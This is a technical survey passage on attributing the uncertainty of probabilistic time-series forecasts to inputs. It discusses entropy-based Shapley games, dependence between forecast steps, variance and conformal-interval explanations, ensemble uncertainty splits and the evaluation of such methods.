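Ordinary Shapley values ignore the direction of time. They treat the same variable at two time steps as two separate players and average over all orders, including those in which the later value is added before the earlier one, as Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) note in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*. They propose time-consistent Shapley values, built by fixing longer and longer stretches of the past at their observed values.

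The *shapr* package also offers asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders that fit a known causal structure. If chronological order is the only order allowed, the subset-entropy game gives each time step the change in forecast entropy when that step arrives. This change is the signed difference *h_j* − *h*_{*j*−1} from entropy saliency when the observed window grows without dropping old steps.

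## Forecasts over several future steps and the dependence between them

When a model forecasts several steps at once, its uncertainty depends on how wide the forecast is at each step and on how strongly the steps depend on one another. In the earlier example of two Gaussian steps, each with a standard deviation of 1, the joint entropy for a correlation of ρ is

$$h = \ln(2\pi e) + \tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

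For a two-step Gaussian forecast with unit variance at each step, raising the correlation ρ between the steps from 0 to 0.9 lowers the joint entropy by 0.83 nats, to 2.01. Each step's own entropy stays at 1.419 nats, so examining the steps separately would miss this reduction.

Whether this change helps depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose the two steps are electricity demand in two successive hours. An operator who can adjust after the first hour benefits, because knowing the first hour's demand cuts the standard deviation of the second from 1 to 0.44. An operator who has to buy fuel for both hours in advance cares about total demand, and its standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 1.95, because a high first hour now tends to come with a high second hour. With a correlation of −0.9, the joint entropy would again be 2.01 nats, because it reflects the strength of the dependence but not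 its direction, while the standard deviation of the total would be only 0.45.

Adding up the entropies of the separate steps can also count the same uncertainty many times. Suppose a model forecasts a pedestrian's sideways position at 45 future steps. The pedestrian will be on either the left or the right at all of them, with small independent deviations at each step. When the pedestrian commits to a side, the entropy of each step falls by 0.693 nats, for a total of 31.2 nats. But the joint entropy falls by only 0.693 nats, because all 45 steps share the same uncertainty about left or right.

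### Why Shapley values treat each output separately

The obvious way to explain a multi-step forecast is to run a separate Shapley calculation on the entropy of each step. An input that affects only the correlation between steps then receives zero credit at every step. One might hope to do better with a rule that shares credit using all the step entropies together.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, considered value functions that return several numbers at once, one per output. They proved that only the ordinary Shapley calculation, applied to each output separately, keeps the standard properties of Shapley values for the whole list.

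The proof starts from a simple game defined by a group of *g* inputs and one output. A subset of inputs is worth 1 in that output if it contains the whole group, and 0 otherwise. Every subset is worth 0 in all other outputs.

1. Inputs outside the group never change the value, so they receive nothing in any output.
2. Inputs inside the group play identical roles, so they all receive the same list of numbers.
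3. The lists must add up to the total value, which is 1 in the chosen output and 0 in the others. Each member of the group therefore receives 1/*g* in the chosen output and 0 in the others.

No credit moves between outputs in this game, and the same is true in general. Any value function that is zero on the empty subset is a weighted sum of such games, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

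The theorem restricts how an analyst divides a set of outputs, but not which outputs they choose. Biccari and colleagues stress that their result depends on applying the properties directly to the list of outputs, and that other approaches could combine the outputs into one number first.

Separate explanations cannot detect the correlation in the example because both step entropies are 1.419 nats whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9. No rule that receives only those two numbers could distinguish the two cases, whatever its properties. This is a simpler reason for the blind spot than the theorem, which Koenen and colleagues cite as proof that the blind spot is "a mathematical necessity". The Shapley calculation can detect the correlation if it is given a quantity that depends on it, such as joint entropy. Koenen and colleagues do this, and it is consistent with the theorem.

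### Three entropy games and a fourth for dependence

Their hierarchy has three levels. Each uses the practical entropy game from the previous section, which averages entropies over the missing inputs. For future steps *Y*₁ to *Y_T*, the value functions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_t(S) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y_t\mid x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] && \text{(marginal)}\\
v_{t\mid<t}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}, x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] && \text{(sequential)}\\
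v_{\text{joint}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T\mid x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] && \text{(joint)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The marginal game explains the uncertainty of one step on its own. The sequential game explains the uncertainty that remains at that step once the earlier steps are known, averaged over the values they might take. The joint game explains the uncertainty of the whole sequence.

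The sequential attributions of an input add up to its joint attribution. By the chain rule of entropy, the joint entropy of any forecast is the sum of its sequential entropies. Averaging over the missing inputs preserves that sum, so for every subset *S*,

$$v_{\text{joint}}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{t\mid<t}(S).$$

The Shapley values then add up in the same way, which proves the result. If the steps are independent given the inputs, the sequential attributions equal the marginal ones, because knowing the earlier steps doesn't change the forecast for later steps.

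A fourth game isolates the dependence. Total correlation is the sum of the step entropies minus the joint entropy:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y_t) - H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T).$$

It is zero when the steps are independent and positive otherwise. Using its average as the value function gives *v*_TC(*S*) = Σ*v_t*(*S*) − *v*_joint(*S*), and the same additivity argument shows that, for each input *j*,

$$\phi_{\text{TC}}(j) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t(j) - \phi_{\text{joint}}(j).$$

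An analyst who has the marginal and joint attributions can therefore get the dependence attribution by subtraction.

A small example shows how the games fit together. Suppose one input sets the standard deviation of two future steps to 1 or 2, and another sets their correlation to 0 or 0.9. All four combinations are equally common. For a record with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9, the attributions in nats are:

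| Game | Input that sets the width | Input that sets the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, step 1 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Marginal, step 2 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Sequential, step 1 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Sequential, step 2 | 0.347 | −0.415 |
| Joint | 0.693 | −0.415 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.415 |

The second input makes the sequence as a whole more predictable without making either step more predictable on its own. The sequential game assigns this input's entire effect to step 2, although the correlation involves both steps equally. Reversing the order of the steps would move the effect to the other step and leave the joint attribution unchanged. Time gives a single series a natural order, but the analyst has to choose an order for several variables forecast for the same moment, such as temperature and humidity.

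Unlike the entropies, total correlation stays the same if an analyst switches from sales to log sales, because it equals the KL divergence between the joint forecast and a forecast with the same distribution at each step but no dependence between steps.

### A test with known answers

Koenen and colleagues first applied the games to a simulated Gaussian forecast with four future steps and four independent inputs. The first input affected only the mean. The second widened the forecast, more so at later steps. The third affected both the width and the correlation, and the fourth affected only the correlation. The variance at step *t* was

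$$\sigma_t^2 = \exp(0.5\,x_2\,t + 0.8\,x_3).$$

In the record being explained, *x*₂ and *x*₃ were both 1, and neighbouring steps had a correlation of about 0.92. The entropy of a Gaussian is half its log variance plus a constant, and each input has mean zero, so the marginal attributions follow from the formula. The second input gets 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 nat at the four steps, and the third gets 0.4 nats at each.

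The fourth input receives exactly zero at every step in the marginal game, but it makes the largest negative contribution in the sequential game. Dependence between the steps lowers this record's joint entropy by about 2.95 nats compared with independent steps. The first input receives zero in every game, as it should.

This confirms that the games separate the intended effects. It provides little evidence about performance on real forecasts, because the simulated process itself served as the model and the entropies had exact formulas.

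### Bike rentals

In the next experiment, Koenen and colleagues trained NGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees to predict a whole distribution. It forecast bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks between 06:00 and 22:00. The model had eight daily inputs: temperature, humidity and wind speed at 06:00, the average temperature of the past week, the previous day's rentals, the day of the week, the year, and whether it was a working day. Its output was a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, so the entropies again had exact formulas. The eight inputs have only 256 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all.

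On one working day, low morning humidity reduced the uncertainty of nearly every daytime block in the marginal game. It contributed less in the sequential game because the earlier blocks already contained part of the same information. On a weekend day with a more uncertain forecast, the morning temperature and the previous day's rentals lowered the joint entropy the most.

The temperature on that weekend day also made the blocks much more dependent on one another. The temperature's marginal attributions add up to its joint attribution plus its dependence attribution. Here the joint attribution is negative and the dependence attribution is large and positive, so the fall in joint entropy is not evidence that any single block became easier to predict. A company deciding how many bikes to put out at noon needs the marginal attribution for the block that includes noon.

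Koenen and colleagues also compared the joint attributions with ordinary SHAP values, which explain the predicted mean. Across the test days, whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the joint uncertainty. Morning temperature and humidity showed the opposite pattern. Because SHAP values are in rentals and entropy attributions are in nats, they rescaled each set to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled values can show that the two methods rank inputs differently, but not how large an input's effect on uncertainty is relative to its effect on the mean.

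The rankings differ, as one would expect if the entropy games explain something that SHAP misses. But nobody knows the correct attributions for these data, so the experiment is better seen as an illustration than as a test of accuracy.

### DeepAR and Chronos on electricity data

The third experiment compared DeepAR, which Koenen and colleagues trained on the electricity data, with Chronos, which they used without further training. Both received a week of history and forecast the next 24 hours in 12 two-hour blocks.

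Koenen and colleagues grouped the 87 inputs (the history and three calendar variables) into six players: hour, weekday, month, the last 24 hours, the three days before that, and the rest of the week.

For each of 100 forecast origins, meaning the times at which the forecasts began, they computed a dependence share:

$$\frac{\sum_j|\phi_{\text{TC}}(j)|}{\sum_j|\phi_{\text{joint}}(j)| + \sum_j|\phi_{\text{TC}}(j)|}.$$

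Chronos had a much larger share than DeepAR, although the two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate (mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.127). For DeepAR, the Gaussian copula and nearest-neighbour estimators closely matched a reference calculated from the model's own step distributions, but they disagreed substantially for Chronos. Koenen and colleagues suggest that Chronos's forecasts may be too complex for a Gaussian copula, and that the nearest-neighbour estimator may also be biased. The size of Chronos's share is therefore uncertain, though both estimators put it well above DeepAR's.

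They describe the share as a diagnostic of how much joint structure a model has learned. That goes too far, because the attributions measure departures from an average, so a large share shows that the dependence varies with the inputs. If a model gave neighbouring steps a correlation of 0.9 whatever its inputs, its total correlation would be high but constant, and every dependence attribution, and therefore the share, would be zero. An analyst can measure how much dependence a model has learned by reporting its average total correlation.

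### Models that forecast each step separately

The hierarchy adds nothing if the model does not represent dependence, as Koenen and colleagues acknowledge. This limit affects many current foundation models, which output a separate distribution for each future step. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies three of them, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, and points out that such outputs do not determine a joint distribution. An analyst can construct one by drawing each step independently, but this adds an assumption of independence.

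Another way is to add correlation afterwards. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, measure the correlation ρ between successive values in the observed series. They then use a Gaussian copula in which steps *i* and *j* have correlation ρ^|*i*−*j*|. For *T* steps, the total correlation is

$$\mathrm{TC} = -\frac{T-1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

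The dependence between the steps is 9.13 nats with 12 steps and ρ = 0.9, and zero with independent draws from the same model. A dependence attribution for these paths would explain how the observed values affected ρ, which is a property of the sampling method and not of the model, so Koenen and colleagues exclude such cases.

The added correlation can still improve the forecasts. Choi and colleagues kept the sampled values at each step fixed and changed only how they joined those values into paths. With 100 paths, adding correlation over time improved a score for dependence between steps by an average of 21.6% across 14 forecasting tasks.

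A model of this kind can also generate the dependence between steps itself if the software runs it autoregressively, but this is slow. On one collection of daily series, Baron and colleagues found their copula to be 3.7 to 100 times faster, depending on the model. Errors in early steps can also grow as the model builds on its own samples, so the analyst may be explaining a worse forecast than the one the model gives directly.

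### Attributions depend on the reference population

As with a single outcome, the attributions in all four games are relative to a population average, and a different reference population can reverse their sign. In the two-step example, the input that set the correlation received −0.415 nats in the joint game because half the reference records had a correlation of 0 and half had 0.9. If half had 0.9 and half had 0.99 instead, the input would receive +0.564 nats, because 0.9 would then be the weaker of the two correlations.

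Shapley explanations generally depend on the reference inputs chosen. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes attributions as contrasts between an input and a chosen set of reference inputs. In its example, a model recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting, and the applicant is a man who is good at lifting. If the references are drawn from the population of applicants, being male receives 0.05 and lifting receives 0.45, because most applicants are men. If all combinations of the two features are equally likely, each feature receives 0.375.

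Even after the population is chosen, a small sample from it can give unstable results. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the same explanation software on the same model and the same refused loan application, and got two lists of the top three features that shared no features. They used 100 background records per run and explained predictions rather than entropy, but the entropy games fill in missing inputs in the same way. The electricity experiment used 25 background windows. Repeating the calculation with a new set of windows would show how much of an attribution comes from the sample.

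## Variance, interval width and model disagreement as alternatives to entropy

Researchers have also explained a forecast's variance, the width of its prediction interval and the disagreement between models. For a single Gaussian, entropy and variance always rise and fall together, but for a forecast with several peaks they may not. In the pedestrian forecast with one peak on each side, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, moving the peaks from one metre to three metres from the centre increases the variance but barely changes the entropy.

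| Forecast | Entropy (nats) | Variance (m²) | Width of central 90% interval (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at −1 and +1 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 2.51 |
| Peaks at −3 and +3 | 0.50 | 9.04 | 6.51 |
| One peak at +1 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| One wide Gaussian centred on 0 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 3.35 |

The entropy stays at 0.50 nats because the pedestrian still has two equally likely options, each as narrow as before. The variance is almost nine times as large because the options are further apart. The wide Gaussian has the same variance as the first forecast but much more entropy, because it also gives probability to the values in between.

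Variance suits a forecast user who must act on a single value and whose loss grows with the square of the error, because it equals the expected squared error of acting on the mean. If the user is choosing between separate responses, entropy is more suitable because it falls when an observation rules out a possible outcome, regardless of how far that outcome was from the others.

Safety margins depend on the bounds of an interval, so someone building a flood wall needs an explanation of an upper bound, such as the 99th percentile. That bound can move a long way while entropy barely changes. Suppose a river forecast has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and new rainfall data add a 2% chance of a two-metre surge. The entropy rises by only 0.098 nats, and the central 90% interval widens from 33 to 35 centimetres. But the variance rises to almost nine times its original value, and the 99th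 percentile rises from 23 centimetres to two metres above the original mean.

### Adding a variance output to a trained model

Many forecasting models output only a mean. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a variance to such a model and then explain it with standard tools:

1. Take a neural network trained to minimise squared error, and add a second output with random starting weights.
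2. Continue training with the Gaussian log loss, which for each record is, up to constants,

$$\ln\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2},$$

where μ̂ is the predicted mean and σ̂² the new output.

3. Apply any attribution method to σ̂² as if it were an ordinary prediction.

The network can learn to predict a variance, even though no record contains one, because the average Gaussian loss for a given input is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error of the predicted mean. Training on squared error first helps because training with the Gaussian loss can be unstable from randomly initialized weights.

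Iversen and colleagues regard the result as aleatoric uncertainty, but this is true only where the predicted mean is right. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the average squared error is 5, and the new output will tend towards 5. An explanation of that output would then cover the model's error as well as the noise.

In their main simulation, five of the 75 inputs controlled the noise and the other 70 controlled the mean. For each test record, they counted how many of the five noise inputs were among the five highest-ranked inputs. With Shapley values, their method found 70% of them, while InfoSHAP found 49% and CLUE found 7%, the same as random guessing. Part of the lead over InfoSHAP may come from the underlying model, because InfoSHAP was applied to boosted decision trees and the other two methods to a neural network. InfoSHAP did as well as their method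 on two real datasets with added noise and an enlarged training set.

The attribution method also matters. In another test, each image contained two handwritten digits, one setting the mean of the outcome and the other its standard deviation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output's score back through the network layer by layer, placed 94% of the importance on the digit that set the standard deviation. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, placed only 38% on that digit.

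Explaining the variance instead of the entropy changes the attributions even for a single Gaussian. An input that always doubles the standard deviation adds 0.693 nats of entropy, but it adds 3 to a variance of 1 and 300 to a variance of 100. The most uncertain records therefore dominate any average of variance attributions over a dataset. InfoSHAP avoids this in its regression tests by explaining the log of the variance.

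### The width of a prediction interval

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors. The analyst sets some records aside, computes the model's absolute error on each, and finds the value *q* that 90% of these errors do not exceed. The forecast plus or minus *q* then contains about 90% of new outcomes, if the new records come from the same population.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, divide the width of these intervals among the inputs with Shapley values. For each subset of inputs, they train a new model on those inputs alone, compute its errors and use the width of its interval as the subset's value. They also divide the upper and lower bounds this way, and cite flood risk as a case where the upper bound matters more than the width.

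The simplest intervals have the same width, 2*q*, for every record, so the attributions are also the same for every record. In the earlier example where *X* sets the mean and *Z* sets the standard deviation, *Z* would receive an attribution of zero. Adding *Z* does not improve the predicted mean, so the errors and their 90th percentile stay the same.

An explanation of one particular forecast needs intervals that adapt to the input. One option is to train a second model to predict the typical size of the error, σ̂(*x*), and use the interval

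$$\hat f(x) \pm q\,\hat\sigma(x),$$

where *f̂*(*x*) is the point forecast and *q* now comes from errors divided by σ̂(*x*). Another is to predict an upper and a lower percentile directly and then adjust both using the errors on the records set aside.

Il Idrissi and colleagues tested both on a simulation much like the one Watson and colleagues used, with one irrelevant input added. The width attributions fell between those for the mean and those for the variance. Retraining probably explains this result, which they present as an extra layer of interpretation. A model retrained without an input relevant to the mean makes larger errors, so its intervals must be wider, and the input gets credit for narrowing them. The subset-entropy game credits such inputs for the same reason.

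Retraining avoids impossible histories because no model receives a filled-in value. However, the attributions then describe what a learning algorithm can achieve with each subset of the inputs, not how the deployed model uses them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since twelve inputs require 4,096 models. Sampling random orders reduces this to at most one model per input per order, but an observed window with 336 cells would still need up to 336 models for each order. Il Idrissi and colleagues leave time series to future work.

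ConformaSegment applies intervals directly to time series. It uses an algorithm called PELT to cut the series where its behaviour changes, then disturbs one segment at a time and records how far the interval's bounds move (Yapicioglu, *Uncertainty Considerations of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems*, 2025).

If the interval is the point forecast plus or minus a fixed *q*, disturbing a segment shifts both bounds by the same amount as the point forecast. The score then explains the point forecast, not its uncertainty. Recalculating *q* on disturbed records would change the width, but only because the errors had changed, so the score would resemble the error explanations discussed earlier.

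The published results do not show which of these the method measures. *ConformaSegment* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) reports average improvements in R², a measure of forecast accuracy, of 42% over saliency maps and 18% over integrated gradients, and improvements in interval coverage of 25.73% and 40.15% respectively. These figures come from tests that removed the highest-ranked segment, and neither accuracy nor coverage shows whether that segment had made the interval wide.

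An interval can also be wide because of the records used to calibrate it. If a dealer forecasts the resale value of many kinds of car, large errors on unusual models widen the interval for a common one. In *ConformaDecompose*, Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) measure this effect by gradually giving less weight to calibration records that are unlike the case being forecast. The reducible part of the width is the difference between the original interval and the narrowest one.

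The procedure keeps a change in the weights only if it narrows the interval, so it cannot reveal an interval that is too narrow. This might happen when the interval for an unusual car is calibrated mostly on common ones. Chance differences between groups of records can also make some of the width look reducible when every group is equally hard to predict. Yapicioglu and colleagues say that the method does not estimate true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and they do not claim a coverage guarantee for the narrowed intervals.

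### Splitting uncertainty into randomness and ignorance

Ensembles offer a more common way to separate the two. Let *p*₁ to *p_M* be the forecasts of *M* models and *p̄* their average. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

These are the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty described earlier, in that order, with the epistemic part written as the members' average KL divergence from the combined forecast. The equation follows from writing out the KL divergence, whose terms in ln *p̄* add up to the total entropy. Variance splits in a similar way:

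$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where μ_m and σ_m² are each member's mean and variance, and μ̄ is the average of the means.

The forecast with peaks at −1 and +1 could arise in two ways. Every ensemble member might predict both peaks, in which case all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Alternatively, half the members might predict only the peak at −1 and the other half only the peak at +1. The total entropy is 0.50 nats either way, but in the second case −0.19 nats are aleatoric and 0.69 are epistemic. The epistemic part exceeds the total because the aleatoric part is negative, which is possible with differential entropy. Percentage shares therefore make little sense for continuous forecasts.

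A forecaster needs to know which part of the uncertainty an observation changed, because the total can stay the same even when its parts change. Suppose a pedestrian makes a gesture that was rare in the training data, and two models make opposite predictions from it.

| Latest observation | Chance of left, by model | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight | 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
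| Makes the rare gesture | 99% and 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Steps left | 99% and 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Entropy saliency computed from total entropy would give the gesture a score of zero, although the gesture changed almost all of the uncertainty from one kind to another. While the pedestrian walks straight, the sensible response is to wait for a sign of which way they will go. After the gesture, an engineer would want more training records that include such a gesture, and a vehicle should rely less on its model until the pedestrian moves.

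The two parts always add up to the total, and their signed changes from one observation to the next add up to the change in the total. An analyst can therefore plot both as the observed window moves.

The split also has practical weaknesses. Ignorance that all the members share does not show up as disagreement. If ten models have never seen the gesture and all output 50% for each side, the formula counts the entire 0.693 nats as aleatoric, even though more data might show that the gesture always means left. The epistemic part also cannot exceed ln *M* for *M* models, which is 0.693 nats for two models and 2.303 for ten. Two confident models that predict −1 and +1 therefore have the same epistemic entropy as two that predict −3 and +3, but the epistemic variance rises from 1 to 9. Variance is the better measure if the size of the disagreement matters.

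### Why disagreement comes from pairs of inputs

If the members of an ensemble output only point forecasts, the variance between their predictions is the only part of the uncertainty that the ensemble provides. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this variance to single inputs and pairs of inputs.

Suppose an ordinary attribution method splits each member's prediction *y_m* into contributions *r_{mi}*, one for each input *i*, that add up to the prediction. A member's distance from the ensemble average is then the sum of its inputs' distances from their own averages:

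$$y_m-\bar y = \sum_i (r_{mi}-\bar r_i).$$

Squaring this sum multiplies every term by every other term. Averaging over the members turns those products into covariances:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} (y_m-\bar y)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j).$$

The terms with *i* = *j* measure how much the members disagree about one input. The others measure whether their disagreements about two inputs reinforce or cancel each other. Take two members that forecast electricity prices from renewable production and demand, with contributions in that order:

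| | Member A | Member B | Variance | Single-input terms | Pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements reinforce | 2 + 1 = 3 | −2 − 1 = −3 | 9 | 4 + 1 | +4 |
| Disagreements cancel | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 1 | 4 + 1 | −4 |

The members disagree equally about each input in both rows, so only the pair terms explain why the ensemble is much more uncertain in the first row.

A user who wants one number per input can keep only the single-input terms, which gives 4 and 1 in both rows, or add to each input's term half the total of every pair that includes it. The second method gives 6 and 3 in the first row and 2 and −1 in the second, where the −1 means that demand reduced the disagreement. Its results are also the Shapley values if a subset's value is defined as the variance of its summed contributions.

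Bley and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with ten networks in each ensemble. They removed inputs in order of importance and scored how quickly the variance fell, with lower scores being better. Covariances of LRP explanations averaged 0.269 when only single-input terms were used and 0.284 when the pairwise terms were divided among the inputs. LRP applied directly to the variance scored 0.288, and sampled Shapley values scored 0.303. The improvement over direct LRP is modest, and Shapley values did better on one dataset.

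Leaving out the pair terms improved the score. Bley and colleagues suggest this is because pair terms are accurate only near the original input, and each removal in the test moves further away from it. The result supports using single-input terms to rank inputs, but those terms can never show that an input reduced uncertainty.

The pairs were more useful in a study of German electricity prices. Ten networks forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices, and their disagreement was high from 9 to 11 February 2020, when storm Sabine caused very high wind power production. The explanation showed strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore looked at demand minus renewable production, and found that throughout that February the networks disagreed more when this difference was low.

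Treating the disagreement between networks as a model of how volatile prices are is less convincing. An average estimated from *n* past records has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the outcomes. If disagreement behaves similarly, it will be high when prices are volatile but also when the conditions are rare. High disagreement on a stormy night with low demand could have either cause. The method also adds up the variances of the 24 hours, so it ignores dependence between them.

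### Shuffled inputs and misplaced confidence

A simpler way to measure an input's effect is to shuffle its values among the test records and see what changes, a technique called permutation importance. In *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty*, Wood (2023) uses it to measure how much average forecast entropy and average log loss rise.

In the earlier example, *Y* has mean *X* and standard deviation *Z*, where *Z* is 1 or 4 with equal probability, independently of *X*. We suppose the model knows this rule exactly.

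| | Before shuffling *Z* | After shuffling *Z* | Importance of *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy (nats) | 2.112 | 2.112 | 0 |
| Average log loss (nats) | 2.112 | 3.870 | 1.758 |

Half the forecasts are still narrow and half are wide, so the average entropy is unchanged. But many of the narrow forecasts now belong to records with widely spread outcomes, so the model is overconfident on those records.

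For a model that is calibrated before shuffling, the gap between the two importances is the amount by which its log loss exceeds its entropy after shuffling. A gap near zero means the model's entropy rose about as much as its log loss. A large positive gap means the model stayed too confident. An engineer can use the gap to anticipate how the model will behave if a sensor starts sending readings that belong to other records, but it does not show that the model is overconfident in normal use.

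Wood proves that the entropy importance is zero for any input independent of the others, because shuffling its values produces another sample from the same population. An input with zero importance can therefore still affect individual forecasts. When Wood predicted concrete strength, age was the most important input by log loss but had little importance by entropy. A separate model could not reliably predict age from the other inputs, which supports independence as the explanation.

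Dependence between inputs has the opposite effect. In a simulation with ten inputs, Wood replaced an irrelevant input with a copy of a relevant one. Measured by log loss, the relevant input became less important, since the copy carried the same information. Measured by entropy, the two copies became the most important inputs, because shuffling one gave them different values, which never happened in the training data.

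Neighbouring steps in a time series often have nearly the same value, so shuffling one step could give that step a high entropy importance mainly because the shuffle creates a jump. Wood accepts this as part of what the method measures. Drawing replacements that are realistic given the other inputs doesn't help, because the altered records would then follow the same distribution as the real ones. The average entropy would not change, and every input would score zero.

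Partial dependence plots show local effects that this average doesn't show. The analyst sets one input to the same value in every record, averages the entropies, and repeats this for other values. In the example with *Z*, the curve is 1.419 nats at *Z* = 1 and 2.805 at *Z* = 4, although the permutation importance is zero. Each point equals the value of the coalition containing only that input in the practical Shapley game, if missing inputs come from other records. Wood also plots one curve per record, since an average can combine records that respond differently.

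The same plots can show misplaced confidence for individual records. In a diabetes dataset, entropy peaked at a blood glucose reading of about 150, where people with and without the disease were both common. Raising the reading further made the models more certain, which lowered the log loss for people who had diabetes but raised it for people who did not.

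## How explanations of uncertainty are tested

Recorded data don't show which observation made a model certain, so researchers can't check explanations against outcomes as they can forecasts. Instead, they test explanations on simulated data with a known answer, check for properties that a good explanation should have, or measure whether explanations help people.

### The simulated conversation

Raman and colleagues simulated a group conversation in which a listener nods to take over from the speaker. Before the nod, the next speaker could be the person to the current speaker's left or right. In the sequence introduced earlier, the nod begins at frame 138, the speaker changes between frames 183 and 228, and the observed window takes 71 positions.

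They first assumed a perfect forecaster, with exact knowledge of which futures are still possible. Saliency peaked at frames 138 and 139, as it should. A position picked at random would be one of these frames only 3% of the time. However, the success follows almost directly from the design, because only the nod changes the possible futures. Using the KL divergence or the unsquared change in entropy would have identified the same moment, so the test confirms that the algorithm works as intended but not that it is better than these alternatives. The height of the peak is arbitrary because it depends on the floor of 10⁻¹⁰ discussed earlier.

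They then trained a real forecasting model on the simulated data. Saliency was still highest at the nod, but it reached only about 0.0005, compared with about 20 for the perfect forecaster. A saliency of 0.0005 corresponds to an entropy change of about 0.02 nats, or a 2% change in a standard deviation. Four standard attribution tools, applied to the same model's predicted means and standard deviations, did not single out the nod.

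The start of the nod leaves the 30-frame window at frame 168. If the model lost the information, a false second peak could appear there. The published curves cover only frames 130 to 150, so they can't show whether one did.

### Real recordings

For real recordings, Raman and colleagues selected a few sequences and compared the saliency curves with the video by eye. Their main example from MatchNMingle, a dataset of 92 people at a cocktail party, shows someone leaving a group. The model observed five seconds at a time and forecast the three seconds that included the departure. Saliency peaked when the person who was about to leave looked away from the group.

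They present this as a hypothesis for experts to test, and it agrees with earlier research on how people end conversations. But the explanation was different in each of their two additional sequences. In one, the salient moment came when a person looked away, and their conversation partner later left. In the other, it came when someone stopped nodding and looking at the speakers. An observer who already knows that someone will leave can probably find a plausible cue near almost any peak. In a stronger test, observers would choose the decisive moment before seeing the curve, and some peaks would be placed at random.

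The peaks were also small. Saliency was around 0.0001 in the main example, which means that entropy changed by about 0.01 nats.

The driving example uses nuScenes, a collection of recordings from vehicles, with forecasts by Trajectron++. Saliency peaked at about 0.1, or a change of roughly 0.3 nats, when the model became more confident that a bus would turn instead of continuing straight. In a second sequence, it peaked when two cars slowed to let a third complete its turn. Both results are plausible, but two selected scenes can't show how often the method finds the right moment.

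Raman and colleagues also compared computing times with DeepSHAP:

| Recording | Entropy saliency | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a group | About 52 milliseconds | 13.5 minutes |
| Turning bus | About 2.5 seconds | 26.3 minutes |

Raman and colleagues state that their comparisons with existing tools are not fair, because none of those tools was designed for a predicted distribution. DeepSHAP also scores each input feature, which entropy saliency can't do. The DeepSHAP times cover only the predicted means, so including the standard deviations would take longer. In the driving data, missing values left some DeepSHAP scores undefined, and Raman and colleagues left these out of the averages. The timings show that entropy saliency is quick to compute, but they don't show that it gives the same information as DeepSHAP in less time.

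### Inputs with known effects

Simulated data can also test attributions to individual inputs. The researcher chooses which inputs control the noise, then checks whether the method finds them. Watson and colleagues and Iversen and colleagues both did this in the experiments described earlier.

A correct post hoc explanation can fail the test because it describes the model, while the known answer describes the data. If an input controls the noise but the model has not learned this, a correct explanation gives that input a score of zero and fails. Koenen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the simulated process as the model, but their test therefore involved no trained model.

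A related test disturbs one input and checks whether its attribution rises. This assumes that an unfamiliar value makes the model less certain. A badly calibrated model may become more certain instead, and a faithful explanation would then give that input a lower attribution. A failed test could therefore be due to either the model or the explanation.

### Removing inputs in order of importance

Removal tests do not require knowing the correct attributions. The researcher ranks the inputs by attribution, replaces them one after another from the highest down, and tracks the model's uncertainty. If the forecast was unusually uncertain and the ranking is right, the uncertainty should fall quickly.

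Removing an observation that makes a forecast unusually confident, such as a pedestrian's step to the left, should raise the uncertainty. A score that rewards only a fall in uncertainty would penalise the correct ranking, so the test has to account for the sign of each attribution.

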